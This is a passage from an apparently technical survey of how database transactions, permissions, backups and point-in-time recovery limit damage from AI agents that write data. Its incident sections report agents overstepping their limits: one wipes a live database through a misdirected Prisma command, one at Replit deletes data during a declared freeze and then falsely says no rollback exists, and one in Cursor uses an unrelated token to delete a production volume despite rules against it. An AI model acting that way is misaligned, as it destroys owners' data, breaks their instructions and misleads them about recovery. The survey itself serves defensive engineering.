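That solution requires the policy to be stored where the transaction can check it. The refund company can do this most simply by keeping the agent's limit in a table in the same database and having each refund transaction take a shared lock on that row. If a manager changes the limit, the change either commits before the refund takes the lock, so the refund uses the new value, or waits a few milliseconds for the refund to commit.

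He and Yu propose a way to cover facts that can't be moved into the database. Before the commit, the runtime requests a signed promise from the outside service that the policy or approval won't change until the write is durable. The promise is valid only for that exact proposal. An expiry date isn't enough, since someone may revoke an approval before it expires. With such promises, the runtime can enforce the strict guarantee described earlier, that nothing the agent relied on has changed. He and Yu call this guarantee Cognitive Serializability, and it also requires the committed writes to fit some serial order.

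The prototype added 3.22 ms to a commit, with 1.14 ms spent on locks, 1.18 ms on verifying the signed promises, and the rest on checking the proposal and writing the receipt. These delays are small, but the prototype holds its database locks while it communicates with the outside services, so a slow approval service would bring back the problem of long transactions. If the runtime crashes, the service must keep its promise until it has proof of how the transaction ended, and the manager can't change the policy until then.

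Like a version check, the strict guarantee rejects a write even when the change to outside facts is harmless. When He and Yu changed outside facts during 20% of transactions, 80.1% of all transactions committed under the strict guarantee and 92.8% under their weaker one, which tests the proposal against current values.

One of He and Yu's results casts some doubt on the weaker guarantee. An agent wants to order 60 units when the company already has 20 on order and a cap of 100. Before the write, the existing orders rise to 45 and the cap falls to 80, so the new order would bring the total to 105, well over the cap. They use these figures as an example of an invalid order, yet their results list the same order as correctly admitted in every run. Either the prototype wrongly admitted the order, or the paper misreports the test. Their claim that the prototype prevented every anomaly is therefore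 not secure.

Selective revalidation and Cognitive Serializability both depend on a complete record of what the agent relied on. When Lyu, Ren and colleagues deleted 5% of the links between a critical fact and the action that depended on it, 5.05% of the unsafe actions got through, and no later step made up for a missing link.

### Checks written by hand

Programmers have been writing checks like these for years. *Many Faces of Ad Hoc Transactions* examines 91 cases in eight popular open-source web applications where developers coordinated database access in their own code instead of leaving it to the database. Fifty-three of the 91 had errors, and 28 had severe consequences, such as overcharging customers or selling goods that weren't in stock.

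The developers often had good reasons. Ten of the cases spanned several web requests, so an open transaction would have held its locks while a person typed. Discourse, a forum program, sends the version of a post to the user's browser and checks it when the user submits the edited text. An agent that reads, thinks and then writes is in much the same position.

In 16 cases, the programmer had written a version or value check by hand but left a gap between the check and the write, the same error as ShiftGuard's separate check. Every check that a framework had generated was correct. A Rails library, for example, adds the version to the WHERE clause if the table has a column called `lock_version`. A company that wants version checks for its agent should use such a feature where one exists, and shouldn't ask the model to write the check each time. In Kalumin and Deshpande's trials, most of the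 tests that models wrote had this kind of race.

Some developers used locks incorrectly. In the online shop Spree, developers used `SELECT ... FOR UPDATE` outside a transaction, so the database released the lock as soon as the statement finished. The lock in the bank transfer example would fail the same way without its `BEGIN`. Other developers locked a row correctly but then used a value they had read before locking it.

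If Spree crashed during a checkout, it could also leave a payment marked as `processing`. After a restart, the shop would neither resume that payment nor start another, so the customer could never complete the order. A runtime that marks payments as reserved while it waits for an agent's output could leave them stuck in the same way. With an ordinary transaction, the database rolls back the uncommitted changes after a crash.

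Spree also had two sets of code for the same operations, one that returned web pages and one that returned data to other programs. Only the first had the checks, so requests through the second could corrupt the data those checks protected. A company would recreate this problem if it gave its agent a refund tool with careful checks and also a general tool for running SQL on the same tables.

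## A migration on a live database and schema changes that cannot be rolled back

On 28 July 2026, a developer lost the contents of a live database when a coding agent ran a command that compares database structures. The developer was using Claude Opus 5 to rework part of a personal website and had let it run commands and fix problems on its own. The site kept its data in Supabase, which hosts PostgreSQL databases, and used Prisma for migrations, the scripts that change a database's structure. *Incident 1676* (AI Incident Database, 2026) and *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report based on the developer's Reddit post, both identify the command as `prisma migrate diff`. The agent had put the live database's address in an option meant for a disposable database.

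### How a comparison emptied 22 tables

`migrate diff` shows the difference between two database structures. If one of them exists only as a folder of migrations, Prisma has to run those migrations to get the structure they produce. Prisma's *About the shadow database* explains that Prisma runs them in a second, temporary database, called the shadow database. Prisma usually creates and deletes this database itself, but some hosting services don't allow that, so the developer has to supply the address of a spare database. Prisma erases everything in the spare database, runs the migrations there and reads the resulting structure.

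The agent gave Prisma the live database's address, so Prisma erased all 22 tables. According to Antipov, the site lost almost 130 entries about software tools, 21 comparison setups, and its users, reviews and likes. The migrations folder was out of date and had no script for the tables of blog posts and API keys, so those two tables disappeared altogether. Backups restored only part of the data, and the developer recovered or rebuilt most of the rest from other sources.

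People make this mistake too. In May 2026, bushmasterhtps reported losing about nine months of a department's records to the same command (*Production Postgres tables missing after Prisma shadow DB command*, 2026). The database had no backups, and Railway, the hosting company, declined to help recover it. Two weeks later, yura250292 described a similar accident on Railway (*Production Data Loss*, 2026). Neither post mentions an agent.

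A transaction opened by the agent's runtime would not have helped. PostgreSQL can roll back the deletion of 22 tables, but Prisma made the change over its own connection and committed it. The command's name also does not suggest danger, so a runtime that requires approval for anything called `drop` or `reset` would probably let `diff` through.

Prisma had focused its safeguards on obviously destructive commands. In version 6.15, it added a confirmation step for when a known coding agent runs a command such as `migrate reset --force` (Prisma, 2025). In July 2026, it removed the reset tool from the set it offers agents over MCP (Prisma, 2026), and eleven days before the incident it extended the confirmation step to `db push --accept-data-loss`. None of these announcements mentions `migrate diff`.

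*Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026), published two days after the incident, argued that the tool should not offer such an action at all, and that warnings are the wrong remedy. Prisma 8 has no shadow database. It plans a migration by comparing two recorded versions of the schema without connecting to any database, so no one can enter the wrong database address at this step.

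### A silent commit in MySQL

In the Prisma incident, the runtime had no transaction around the deletion. On MySQL, a schema change can also commit a transaction that the runtime did open. Suppose the refund agent leaves out the date again, then decides to add a column for the reason behind each refund. The runtime checks the row count only after the agent's last statement:

```sql
BEGIN;

UPDATE payments
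SET    status = 'refunded', refund_task = 71
WHERE  source = 'retry'
  AND  amount = 40.00
  AND  status = 'paid';                   -- 4180 rows

ALTER TABLE payments
ADD COLUMN refund_reason VARCHAR(200);    -- commits the UPDATE

ROLLBACK;                                 -- succeeds, undoes nothing
```

The same statements run on PostgreSQL, with a different result. The table shows what another program finds when it looks for the refunds of task 71:

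| After this statement | MySQL | PostgreSQL |
|---|---|---|
| `UPDATE` | 0 refunds | 0 refunds |
| `ALTER TABLE` | 4,180 refunds | no answer until the transaction ends |
| `ROLLBACK` | 4,180 refunds and a new column | 0 refunds and no new column |

Both databases accept the ROLLBACK without an error, so with MySQL the runtime would report the refunds as undone while the payout program was sending $167,200 to customers.

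MySQL's manual lists the statements that end a transaction "as if you had done a COMMIT" before running them. Because the commit comes first, the refunds would be permanent even if the ALTER then failed, for example because the column already existed. The list also includes statements that few people would think of as schema changes, such as GRANT, LOCK TABLES and a second BEGIN. An agent investigating a slow query might run ANALYZE TABLE to refresh the database's statistics, which also commits the transaction. CREATE TEMPORARY TABLE doesn't commit the transaction, but the table remains after a rollback.

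Writes after the schema change may also be impossible to roll back, because the schema change has ended the transaction. The PostgreSQL wiki's *Transactional DDL in PostgreSQL* shows this with an old version of MySQL. After BEGIN, CREATE TABLE, INSERT and ROLLBACK, both the table and its row are still there. In another run, with autocommit off, only the empty table remains. With autocommit off, MySQL opens a new transaction for the next write, so a later ROLLBACK can undo it. A runtime on MySQL should therefore send `SET autocommit = 0` before it starts, so that it can roll back writes made after the schema change, though not those made before it.

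The silent commit can also make the saved copy recommended for GoEx's reversal policy unreliable. The code for that copy created the table `undo_71` from a query, inside the same transaction as the agent's UPDATE. MySQL commits before and after creating a table from a query, so the copy and the UPDATE would no longer share a snapshot, and another program could change a payment's status between them. The runtime can avoid this by creating an empty `undo_71` before BEGIN and filling it with an INSERT inside the transaction.

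Savepoints give a late warning of a silent commit. The commit removes them, so `ROLLBACK TO SAVEPOINT step_1` fails with an error where a plain ROLLBACK would appear to succeed. It is better to stop the schema change from reaching the database. A short list of permitted statements does this, and MySQL also has a less familiar method:

```sql
XA START 'task_71';
-- the agent's UPDATE goes here
ALTER TABLE payments
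ADD COLUMN refund_reason VARCHAR(200);    -- refused
XA END 'task_71';
XA ROLLBACK 'task_71';                    -- undoes the UPDATE
```

XA is a standard for transactions that span several databases, but it also works with one. MySQL rejects any statement that would cause an implicit commit while an XA transaction is active. According to MariaDB's *SQL statements Causing an Implicit Commit*, MariaDB does the same and returns error 1400.

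### Surviving a crash and undoing a change

Since version 8.0, MySQL has offered "atomic" schema changes, but Oracle's *MySQL 9.5 Reference Manual Including MySQL NDB Cluster 9.5* states that the feature "is not transactional". It protects a single statement against a crash. If an agent sends `DROP TABLE refunds, customers` and the server loses power halfway, MySQL drops either both tables or neither.

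Before making a schema change, InnoDB records in a hidden log how to finish or reverse it. It then makes the change, commits it, and only afterwards deletes the files of any dropped tables. After a crash, the server uses the log to complete a committed change or reverse an unfinished one. But the commit is part of the statement, so by the time the runtime receives a reply, the database can no longer undo anything.

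The difference matters most for a migration with several statements. Suppose the migration adds a column, fills it and then adds a constraint, which fails because of bad data. On MySQL, the new column stays. If the agent reruns the migration, it fails at the first step because the column already exists, and the agent has to work out how much of the script has taken effect. On PostgreSQL, the runtime can put the whole migration in one transaction and roll back every step.

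PostgreSQL can roll back a schema change because it stores each table's description as rows in its own system tables, and a rollback discards changes to those rows the same way it discards an UPDATE. It also keeps a dropped table's file on disk until the transaction commits.

### Schema changes in five databases

The PostgreSQL wiki quotes the rules for Oracle and SQL Server, and canmydb's *Transactional DDL*, a list of database features, gives SQLite's.

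| Database | A rollback can undo | Commits the transaction | Refuses to run inside a transaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| PostgreSQL | almost all schema changes | none | creating or dropping a database, building an index with CONCURRENTLY |
| MySQL | none | almost all | schema changes, if the transaction is an XA one |
| Oracle | none | CREATE, ALTER, DROP, RENAME | none |
| SQL Server | most, at the default isolation level | none | ALTER TABLE and index changes, under snapshot isolation |
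| SQLite | CREATE, ALTER, DROP | none | none |

Oracle commits the transaction's earlier work, then runs the schema change as its own transaction. SQL Server restricts schema changes because it doesn't keep old versions of a table's description, so a transaction reading an old snapshot of the data would have no matching table description.

For an agent's owner, it is much better for the database to refuse a command than to silently commit the transaction. After a refusal, the earlier changes are still uncommitted, and the runtime can roll back to a savepoint and continue. PostgreSQL's *DROP DATABASE* (2025) states that the command can't run inside a transaction block, so a runtime that always sends BEGIN first needs no special rule to block it.

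The error message can still mislead an agent, because "cannot run inside a transaction block" suggests running the command outside one. Madden describes the same problem with older migration tools, whose warnings named the option that would override them, such as `--force` or `--accept-data-loss`. In one case Madden cites, an agent asked to change one field dropped 87 tables. The runtime should replace such a message with one saying that the task doesn't permit the command.

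PostgreSQL also refuses to run CREATE INDEX CONCURRENTLY inside a transaction, so an index build can't both be rolled back with a transaction and leave the table open to writes. An ordinary build can be part of a transaction but, according to PostgreSQL's *CREATE INDEX*, blocks all writes to the table until it finishes. The CONCURRENTLY option lets other programs keep writing. Bytebase's *How to Use Postgres CREATE INDEX CONCURRENTLY* explains that this kind of build can't run inside another transaction because it commits several of its own. If it fails, it leaves an invalid index that somebody has to drop.

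### An exclusive lock until the commit

Even when a schema change can be rolled back, keeping its transaction open for a check is much more disruptive than doing the same for an `UPDATE`, because most forms of `ALTER TABLE` take an `ACCESS EXCLUSIVE` lock, which blocks even reads. According to PostgreSQL's *ALTER TABLE* documentation, a command that makes several changes takes the strictest lock that any of them needs.

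| Schema change in PostgreSQL | What other programs can do with the table |
|---|---|
| most forms of ALTER TABLE, DROP TABLE, TRUNCATE | nothing |
| CREATE INDEX, CREATE TRIGGER | read |
| CREATE INDEX CONCURRENTLY, VALIDATE CONSTRAINT | read and write |

Adding an empty column takes a few milliseconds, however large the table is. But if the runtime then waits 45 seconds with the transaction open while a model inspects the result, no other program can use `payments` during that time. At 200 queries per second, blocked queries would fill a pool of 100 connections in half a second. If the runtime waited for a person to review the change instead, the outage would last as long as the review.

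An ALTER TABLE can block traffic while it is still waiting to start. Suppose an agent opens a transaction, reads a few payments and leaves the transaction open while the model generates its next step. The read holds a weak lock on the table, which conflicts only with `ACCESS EXCLUSIVE`. If a programmer then sends an ALTER TABLE that needs `ACCESS EXCLUSIVE`, it has to wait for the agent's transaction to end. Every later SELECT on the table queues behind it, even though neither the agent nor the programmer has changed anything. A lock timeout on the programmer's session limits how long this lasts. The agent can also avoid the problem by reading under autocommit, as it does with ShiftGuard.

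If the runtime sets a savepoint just before a schema change, rolling back to it releases the exclusive lock at once, so the agent can plan its next attempt without blocking other sessions. To hold the lock only briefly when the change succeeds, the runtime should finish all the slow checks first, run the ALTER TABLE last and commit immediately.

Some changes need more than one transaction to avoid a long lock. To require positive amounts, a company could use two statements:

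```sql
ALTER TABLE payments
ADD CONSTRAINT amount_positive CHECK (amount > 0) NOT VALID;

ALTER TABLE payments
VALIDATE CONSTRAINT amount_positive;
```

With NOT VALID, PostgreSQL applies the rule to new writes without examining existing rows, so it needs the exclusive lock only briefly. VALIDATE then reads the whole table, which may take minutes, under a lock that lets other programs read and write. If the runtime wraps both statements in one transaction so it can undo them together, the exclusive lock lasts through the whole scan.

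### Why a down migration doesn't bring back data

Many migration tools let a programmer write an undo script, or "down" migration, to accompany each change. Suppose the company decides it no longer needs customers' phone numbers:

```sql
-- up
ALTER TABLE customers DROP COLUMN phone;

-- down
ALTER TABLE customers ADD COLUMN phone text;
```

After both scripts have run, the table has its old structure, but every phone number is empty. A test that compares only structures would pass. Like GoEx's undo statements, the script can't write back values that nobody saved.

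A ROLLBACK before the commit would have kept the numbers. PostgreSQL drops a column by marking it as dropped in the table's description and leaves the stored values in place, so a rollback only has to discard the new description. After the commit, SQL can no longer reach those values, even if someone adds a column with the same name, because PostgreSQL treats it as a new column.

Conversions lose data less visibly. If a migration rounds `amount` to whole dollars, $19.99 becomes $20, and a down migration that restores the decimal places produces $20.00. Merging first and last names into one column also loses data, because the merged value "Mary Ann Lee" doesn't show where the first name ends.

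A down migration can do harm even when the original change was safe. Adding a `refund_reason` column destroys nothing, but the down migration drops it. If the support desk has been entering reasons for two weeks, an agent told to "revert the last migration" will delete all of them. Down migrations are useful on a developer's test database, where nobody minds losing the data, or in the first moments after a change. On a live database, it is usually safer to write a new migration that fixes the problem and keeps the column.

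### Add, copy, switch, and drop later

A staged change keeps the old data in place until everyone has stopped needing it. Suppose the company wants to replace `amount`, in dollars, with `amount_cents`, a whole number:

| Stage | Change | How to go back |
|---|---|---|
| Add | create an empty column `amount_cents` | drop it, with nothing lost |
| Write both | programs fill both columns for new payments | stop filling the new one |
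| Copy | fill `amount_cents` for old payments, in batches | ignore the copied values |
| Switch | programs read `amount_cents` but still write both | read `amount` again |
| Drop | weeks later, remove `amount` | restore a backup |

Only the last stage destroys anything. The copying can run as many short transactions, each with its own row count, so it never locks many payments for long:

```sql
UPDATE payments
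SET    amount_cents = round(amount * 100)
WHERE  id BETWEEN 1 AND 10000
  AND  amount_cents IS NULL;
```

Before the switch, a query can confirm that no payment disagrees:

```sql
SELECT count(*)
FROM   payments
WHERE  amount_cents IS DISTINCT FROM round(amount * 100);   -- 0
```

An agent can do most of this work with little risk, because a mistake in the new column leaves the old one intact. A person needs to approve only the switch and the drop. Once programs have stopped writing to the old column, the company can rename it for a few days before dropping it. Any program that still uses `amount` will then fail with an error, and renaming the column back fixes the program in milliseconds.

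Staging is especially valuable on MySQL and Oracle because these databases commit each schema change separately, so other programs can see a migration's intermediate states. A staged change makes sure that programs can work with each of those states. However, a change that could be one line of SQL then takes several software releases and leaves duplicate data in the table for weeks.

The staged method also avoids direct renames, which can break any copy of a program that still uses the old name. A Prisma checklist from PasteCode recommends adding the new field, moving the data and then dropping the old field.

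### Rehearsing on a copy

Testing a migration on a copy of the live database shows whether it works with the company's actual data. A constraint that passes on ten invented payments may fail on the real table because of three old rows with negative amounts. A copy of the same size also gives a rough idea of how long the migration takes, but not of how long it will wait for locks, because no customers are using the copy.

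Rehearsing a migration carries its own risk. In the July incident, the agent pointed the rehearsal at the live data instead of a shadow database, which is meant for rehearsing migrations. Prisma's documentation warns against using the same address for both databases, but the warning didn't prevent the mistake. It is safer to give the rehearsal a password that works only on the copy, so that a wrong address results in a failed login.

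Prisma 8 also stores a marker in each database that records its schema version, and a migration will not run unless the database is at the version it starts from. Madden writes that this stops a migration sent to the wrong address, but it does so only if the two databases' versions differ. A company's test and live databases often have the same version, particularly just before a new migration, and the migration could then run on either.

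Each Prisma 8 operation also has a check that runs before it and another that runs after it. In Madden's example, which adds a phone column, Prisma first confirms that the column is missing and then that it exists. These checks would catch a half-finished migration, but they test the database's structure, so a step that copies wrong values into a new column would need its own check, like the comparison of dollars and cents. Prisma labels each operation too, so that reviewers can find the destructive ones.

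### A separate permission for schema changes

Most agents that write data have no need to change tables. In PostgreSQL, only a table's owner or an administrator can alter or drop it, so the runtime can connect with a role that owns nothing:

```sql
CREATE ROLE refund_agent LOGIN;
GRANT SELECT, UPDATE ON payments, customers TO refund_agent;
GRANT SELECT, INSERT ON refunds TO refund_agent;
```

A migration tool, by contrast, needs the owner's credentials. If the company keeps those in a settings file that the agent can read, the restricted role offers no protection.

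On MySQL, the runtime has to keep ALTER and DROP statements from reaching the server, even when the agent lacks the privileges to run them. MySQL silently commits the open transaction before it runs such a statement, so an ALTER TABLE that it rejects for lack of permission has probably already committed the earlier UPDATE.

Written instructions are a weaker safeguard. *Codex CLI for Database Schema Migrations* (Vaughan, 2026) recommends a file of rules for a coding agent, including a ban on dropping tables or columns without explicit confirmation. Such rules are useful because they shape the migrations the agent writes, but they don't stop an agent that ignores or misreads them. The ban also wouldn't have applied to the July incident, because the agent didn't write a migration that dropped anything.

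If an agent has to change the schema, it can write the migration and let another program run it. In July 2026, Madden announced such a service for databases that Prisma hosts. On request, it will run the migration on a copy of the live database and report any errors, or back up the live database and run the migration there. The agent will hold a token for the service instead of the database password. The agent then can't access the tables directly, but if its token can start any migration, it can start one that drops a column. The service would also need to require a person's approval for every operation labelled destructive, and prevent the agent's token from giving that approval.

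## Replit and PocketOS: deletions found after they took effect

In July 2025, a coding agent deleted the live database of an app that Jason Lemkin was building on Replit, a service that writes and hosts software from plain-language requests. The database held records of 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies. Lemkin discovered the deletion only after it had taken effect, when a ROLLBACK could not reverse it.

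Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* gives the instruction as "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission", and SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding* counts eleven warnings in capital letters. Lemkin hadn't realized that the app used one database for both testing and live data. When some queries returned no rows, the agent ran destructive commands on that database. It later wrote that it had "panicked", but an explanation that a model produces after the event is weak evidence of the cause.

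### A false answer about the backup

The agent also told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database, so nobody could restore the data. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and it worked, according to the posts quoted in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025). Fortune (2025) describes the recovery as manual, while in IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* (2026), Replit spokesperson Patrick Purvis credits the app's checkpoints. Both accounts can be true, since a person has to choose the checkpoint and start the restore.

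Replit had introduced these checkpoints two months earlier. Each one covers the database as well as the code (Soto, 2025, *Replit App History*). Neon, which hosted the databases, typically kept up to seven days of changes. Replit could therefore create a branch of the database as it stood at a checkpoint and replace the current database with it.

The seven-day limit made the agent's false answer dangerous. If Lemkin had believed it and spent a week rebuilding the records by hand, the history could have expired. Purvis says that Replit now makes the agent search the documentation before answering. This should help, but the documentation describes the service in general, and a user who has lost data needs a list of the restore points that exist for their app. The host can display that list without a model.

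The restore also returns the agent's memory to the checkpoint. The agent then has no record of the deletion, or of a freeze that its user announced after the checkpoint, so the user should repeat the freeze instruction before letting the agent continue.

### Enforcing a freeze in the database

A transaction could have kept this deletion uncommitted if the agent's SQL had gone through a runtime. During a freeze, the expected number of changed rows is zero, so the runtime would have rolled back any change. But the agent could have bypassed that transaction with a tool that opens its own connection, as happened in the July 2026 migration incident.

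Permissions are simpler here. Lemkin concluded that nobody can enforce a code freeze on a platform like Replit, which may be true of program files that the agent edits all day. For the data, one command is enough:

```sql
REVOKE INSERT, UPDATE, DELETE, TRUNCATE
ON ALL TABLES IN SCHEMA public FROM app_agent;
```

This works only if the agent's role doesn't own the tables and has no other role that can write to them.

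According to SaaStr, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded within 72 hours by announcing separate databases for development and production, better rollbacks, and a planning-only mode for the agent. Replit's *Production databases* now states that the agent cannot modify the production database and can only read a copy of it. Changes to the structure of the development database still reach production when the user publishes the app, but Replit first flags any that could remove data and waits for approval. The user has to read these prompts carefully, because publishing drops the data in a renamed column unless the user confirms that it is a rename.

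### A deletion beneath the database

PocketOS lost its database without any SQL being run. The company makes software that car rental businesses use for bookings, payments and vehicle tracking, and it hosted its data on the cloud provider Railway. Its founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that on Friday, 24 April 2026, an agent in the code editor Cursor was running Claude Opus 4.6 on a routine task in the staging environment, a separate setup for testing. The agent found that some credentials didn't match and decided to fix this by deleting a volume, the storage on which a server keeps its files.

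The agent looked for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage the company's domain names, without realizing that it gave full access to the account. The agent sent Railway a single `volumeDelete` request, and nine seconds later the production database and the backups on the same volume were gone.

Both Cursor's instructions and the project's rules prohibited the agent from running destructive commands. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging.

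A transaction could not have helped PocketOS, because the request went to Railway's API, which programs use to control the service, and the database server never received a statement that it could hold or reject. A rollback also needs the files that the agent deleted. PostgreSQL, for example, keeps old row versions in the same files as the current ones, so losing the volume destroys both the data and the old versions needed to undo changes.

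### What PocketOS got back

Reports disagree about the outcome. In *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, Jacobs (2026) describes the three months of data since the last usable backup as permanently lost, and Techzine also writes that PocketOS could not fully recover it. Both follow Crane's first post, written while PocketOS was running on that old backup and Railway had not yet said whether it could recover anything.

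Railway recovered the data. Crane announced this in a post dated 27 April, which Tom's Hardware quotes in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Abdelwahab writes in Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that the customer is back "with all their data". Abdelwahab mentions that Railway keeps offsite disaster backups for every customer, but not whether the recovery used them.

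The deletion still disrupted PocketOS's customers. On Saturday, people arrived to collect rental cars and the businesses had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping reconstruct bookings from emails, calendars and the payment company Stripe. PocketOS presumably also had to combine the recovered data with anything customers had entered into the old copy in the meantime.

Other customers couldn't count on the same result. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a customer asked Railway to recover a volume that the same API request had deleted eleven days before the PocketOS deletion. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent.

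### Narrow permissions, delayed deletion and separate backups

GoEx's idea of confining damage in advance applies directly to storage, where the first limit is on what a token can do. Crane complained that every Railway token had full authority. Abdelwahab replied that Railway already offered tokens limited to a single workspace, project or environment, but admitted that the creation process made the broadest token the easiest to choose. A token for staging alone would probably have stopped the agent from reaching production. Crane needed a token that could change domain names but not delete storage, and neither Crane nor Abdelwahab describes one.

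Delayed deletion is useful when the permissions are wrong. The host disconnects the volume at once but keeps its contents for a fixed time, during which the owner can restore them. Before the incident, Railway's website gave customers 48 hours to reverse a deletion, but its API deleted immediately. Railway then added the same delay to the API and postponed the deletion of the backups.

A 48-hour grace period is enough for a database that many people use, because its disappearance causes an outage, but it is less safe for an archive that somebody opens once a month. Even a business database could be lost if an agent deleted it on Friday afternoon and nobody looked until Monday. The grace period also has to cover every way of destroying the data. According to a reply in another forum thread, *Production Data Loss*, Railway's applied to deleted volumes but not to wiped ones, which stay in place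 but lose their contents.

A company can delay the deletion of rows as well, by letting its agent mark them instead of removing them:

```sql
GRANT SELECT, UPDATE (deleted_at) ON customers TO support_agent;
```

A scheduled program with a different role then erases rows 30 days after the agent marked them. The drawback is that every other program must ignore marked rows, and one that doesn't may bill a deleted customer.

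The last protection is a backup that the agent can't delete with its credentials. Railway's ordinary backups don't qualify, because Railway still states that wiping a volume deletes all of its backups. It recommends keeping separate dumps (exported copies of the data) to guard against this. A copy stored elsewhere is still at risk if the same account controls it, because an agent with a token like Crane's could delete both.

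Protecting the volume does not protect its data from a bad SQL statement. In *Volume data loss*, a customer's tables were empty although the volume was healthy. The customer had never configured backups, so Railway had nothing to restore.

| Protection | Bad SQL, found hours after the commit | Deleted volume |
|---|---|---|
| Transaction held for a check | too late | no help |
| Live replica | no help, because it copies the error | helps if it has its own storage |
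| Delayed deletion of volumes | no help | helps until the delay ends |
| Backups on the same volume | help | gone with the volume |
| Backups under another account | help | help |

Another option, described in the documentation for Pigsty's PostgreSQL distribution, is a replica kept some hours behind the primary. It still has the old data if somebody notices the error before the replica applies it.

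### Restoring a database to a chosen moment

A nightly backup can restore only last night's data. Point-in-time recovery can restore the database as it was at any moment, such as one minute before a mistake. It uses the log in which a database records every change for protection against crashes. As PostgreSQL's *Continuous Archiving and Point-in-Time Recovery (PITR)* explains, the method has two parts. The company makes a base backup, which is a copy of all the database's files, and from then on it archives each log file as PostgreSQL fills it. To recover, PostgreSQL starts from the base backup and repeats the logged changes in order until it reaches the chosen moment:

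```
restore_command      = 'cp /archive/%f "%p"'
recovery_target_time = '2026-03-05 09:59:00'
```

By default, PostgreSQL then pauses and accepts queries but no writes, so an administrator can check that the missing rows are back. PostgreSQL can continue to a later target if the first was too early, but if the first was too late, recovery has to start again from the base backup.

If one log file is missing from the archive, PostgreSQL can't replay anything after it. A server that writes 5 GB of log per hour needs 840 GB for a week's archive, plus space for the base backup. During recovery, copying a 500 GB base backup at 200 MB per second takes about 42 minutes before the replay begins. If an agent deletes the server's storage, the company also loses the changes in the log file that PostgreSQL hadn't yet archived. The setting `archive_timeout` limits this loss by making PostgreSQL close a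 log file and archive it after a given time, even if it isn't full.

Hosting companies now offer point-in-time recovery. Railway's *Point-in-Time Recovery* describes an option that archives the log to a storage bucket outside the volume. Replit's *Data recovery* describes a history of 7 or 28 days for production databases, depending on the plan.

The worst effect of restoring a database is the loss of other people's work. Suppose the refund runtime had no check, so the 4,180 refunds committed at 10:00, and the support desk noticed them at 16:00. Restoring the database to 09:59 would remove the false refunds along with six hours of everyone's writes. If the company takes 300 payments an hour, it would lose the records of 1,800 payments, and the billing program might charge those customers again. The payout program would already have sent some of the refunds, but the restored table would show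 those payments as `paid`, with no record of the refunds.

PocketOS had a milder version of this problem while it ran on the old backup. Its newest customers were missing from the database, but Stripe kept billing them.

PostgreSQL's method also restores every database on the server together, so it can't return `payments` to 09:59 without returning every other table to that time too. A full restore makes sense when the whole database is gone, or when hardly anyone has written to it since the error. When 4,180 rows among millions are wrong, a full restore would probably do more damage than the agent did.

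### Repairing only the agent's rows

Alternatively, an administrator can leave the live database running, recover the 09:59 version on a second server, and copy the old values of the affected rows back into the live tables. This keeps the other work from those six hours, but somebody has to know which rows the agent changed.

The `refund_task` column answers that for the refunds. A more general solution is a trigger that records every change:

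```sql
CREATE FUNCTION log_change() RETURNS trigger
LANGUAGE plpgsql AS $$
BEGIN
  INSERT INTO change_log (task, tbl, old_row, new_row, changed_at)
  VALUES (current_setting('app.task', true), TG_TABLE_NAME,
          to_jsonb(OLD), to_jsonb(NEW), now());
  RETURN NULL;
END $$;

CREATE TRIGGER log_payments
AFTER INSERT OR UPDATE OR DELETE ON payments
FOR EACH ROW EXECUTE FUNCTION log_change();
```

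The runtime sends `SET LOCAL app.task = '71'` after each BEGIN to label the agent's changes with its task. The agent's role needs permission to insert into `change_log` but should not be able to update or delete there. It also shouldn't have TRUNCATE on `payments`, because TRUNCATE doesn't fire row triggers. Avinash Rajeev of the consultancy PwC recommends a similar approach in IT Brew, in which an ordinary script performs the critical step, records who changed what, and writes an "undo file" with the original state.

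With the old values in the log, the company doesn't need the second server for this repair. It still can't simply write them all back, because other people may have acted on the wrong rows since 10:00:

| What has happened to the payment since | Repair |
|---|---|
| nothing | restore the old status |
| the payout program has sent the money | keep `refunded`, and decide whether to ask for the money back |
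| the support desk has changed the row | a person compares the two changes |

The trigger fires for every program, so a query on `change_log` can find the rows that somebody changed later. The payout program's records show which refunds it has sent.

Errors that spread to rows the agent never touched are harder to find. Suppose that at noon a program closes the accounts of customers with no paid charge in the past year. The false refunds make 300 active customers look inactive, so the program closes their accounts too. Correcting `payments` doesn't reopen them. If `customers` has the same trigger, the log shows that a program closed the 300 accounts but doesn't link the closures to the agent's mistake, because the trigger records only writes, not reads. Mraz, Şerban and colleagues propose recording everything each agent reads, but that wouldn't help here because the program that read the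 false refunds wasn't an agent.

Other programs can act on the wrong data until someone discovers it. The company can find it sooner by running its pre-commit checks again on committed data. For example, the query that looks for each refund's twin payment could run every ten minutes, and by 10:10 it would have found 4,168 refunds without one.

Rubrik, a data-security company, sells a product that uses snapshots to undo an agent's changes to files, databases and code. But its general manager for AI, Devvret Rishi, told IT Brew that bank transfers and actions outside a company's own systems are harder to undo.

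## Atomix: undo for effects beyond the database

Rishi's warning about bank transfers applies to the refund task as soon as the agent moves money itself. Suppose the company retires its payout program and gives the agent two tools, one that refunds a card through a payment provider and one that sends email. The agent inserts 12 refund rows, refunds 12 cards, emails 12 customers and marks 12 payments as refunded, all while the runtime holds one transaction open. Just before COMMIT, the database connection drops, and PostgreSQL rolls the transaction back.

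| | Before the task | After the rollback |
|---|---|---|
| Refund rows | 0 | 0 |
| Payments marked as refunded | 0 | 0 |
| Money returned to cards | $0 | $480 |
| Emails sent | 0 | 12 |

The database now shows 12 customers who are still owed $40. If the agent repeats the task, every check will pass and the customers will get the money twice.

Committing first causes the opposite error. If the runtime crashes between the commit and the calls to the provider, the table shows 12 refunds that nobody has paid. The old payout program avoided both problems because the agent only changed a row and the program sent the money after the commit. Programmers call this a transactional outbox. It works well for effects that developers have planned for, but an agent may have dozens of tools and often needs a tool's reply before it can choose the next step.

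### Sagas and compensating actions

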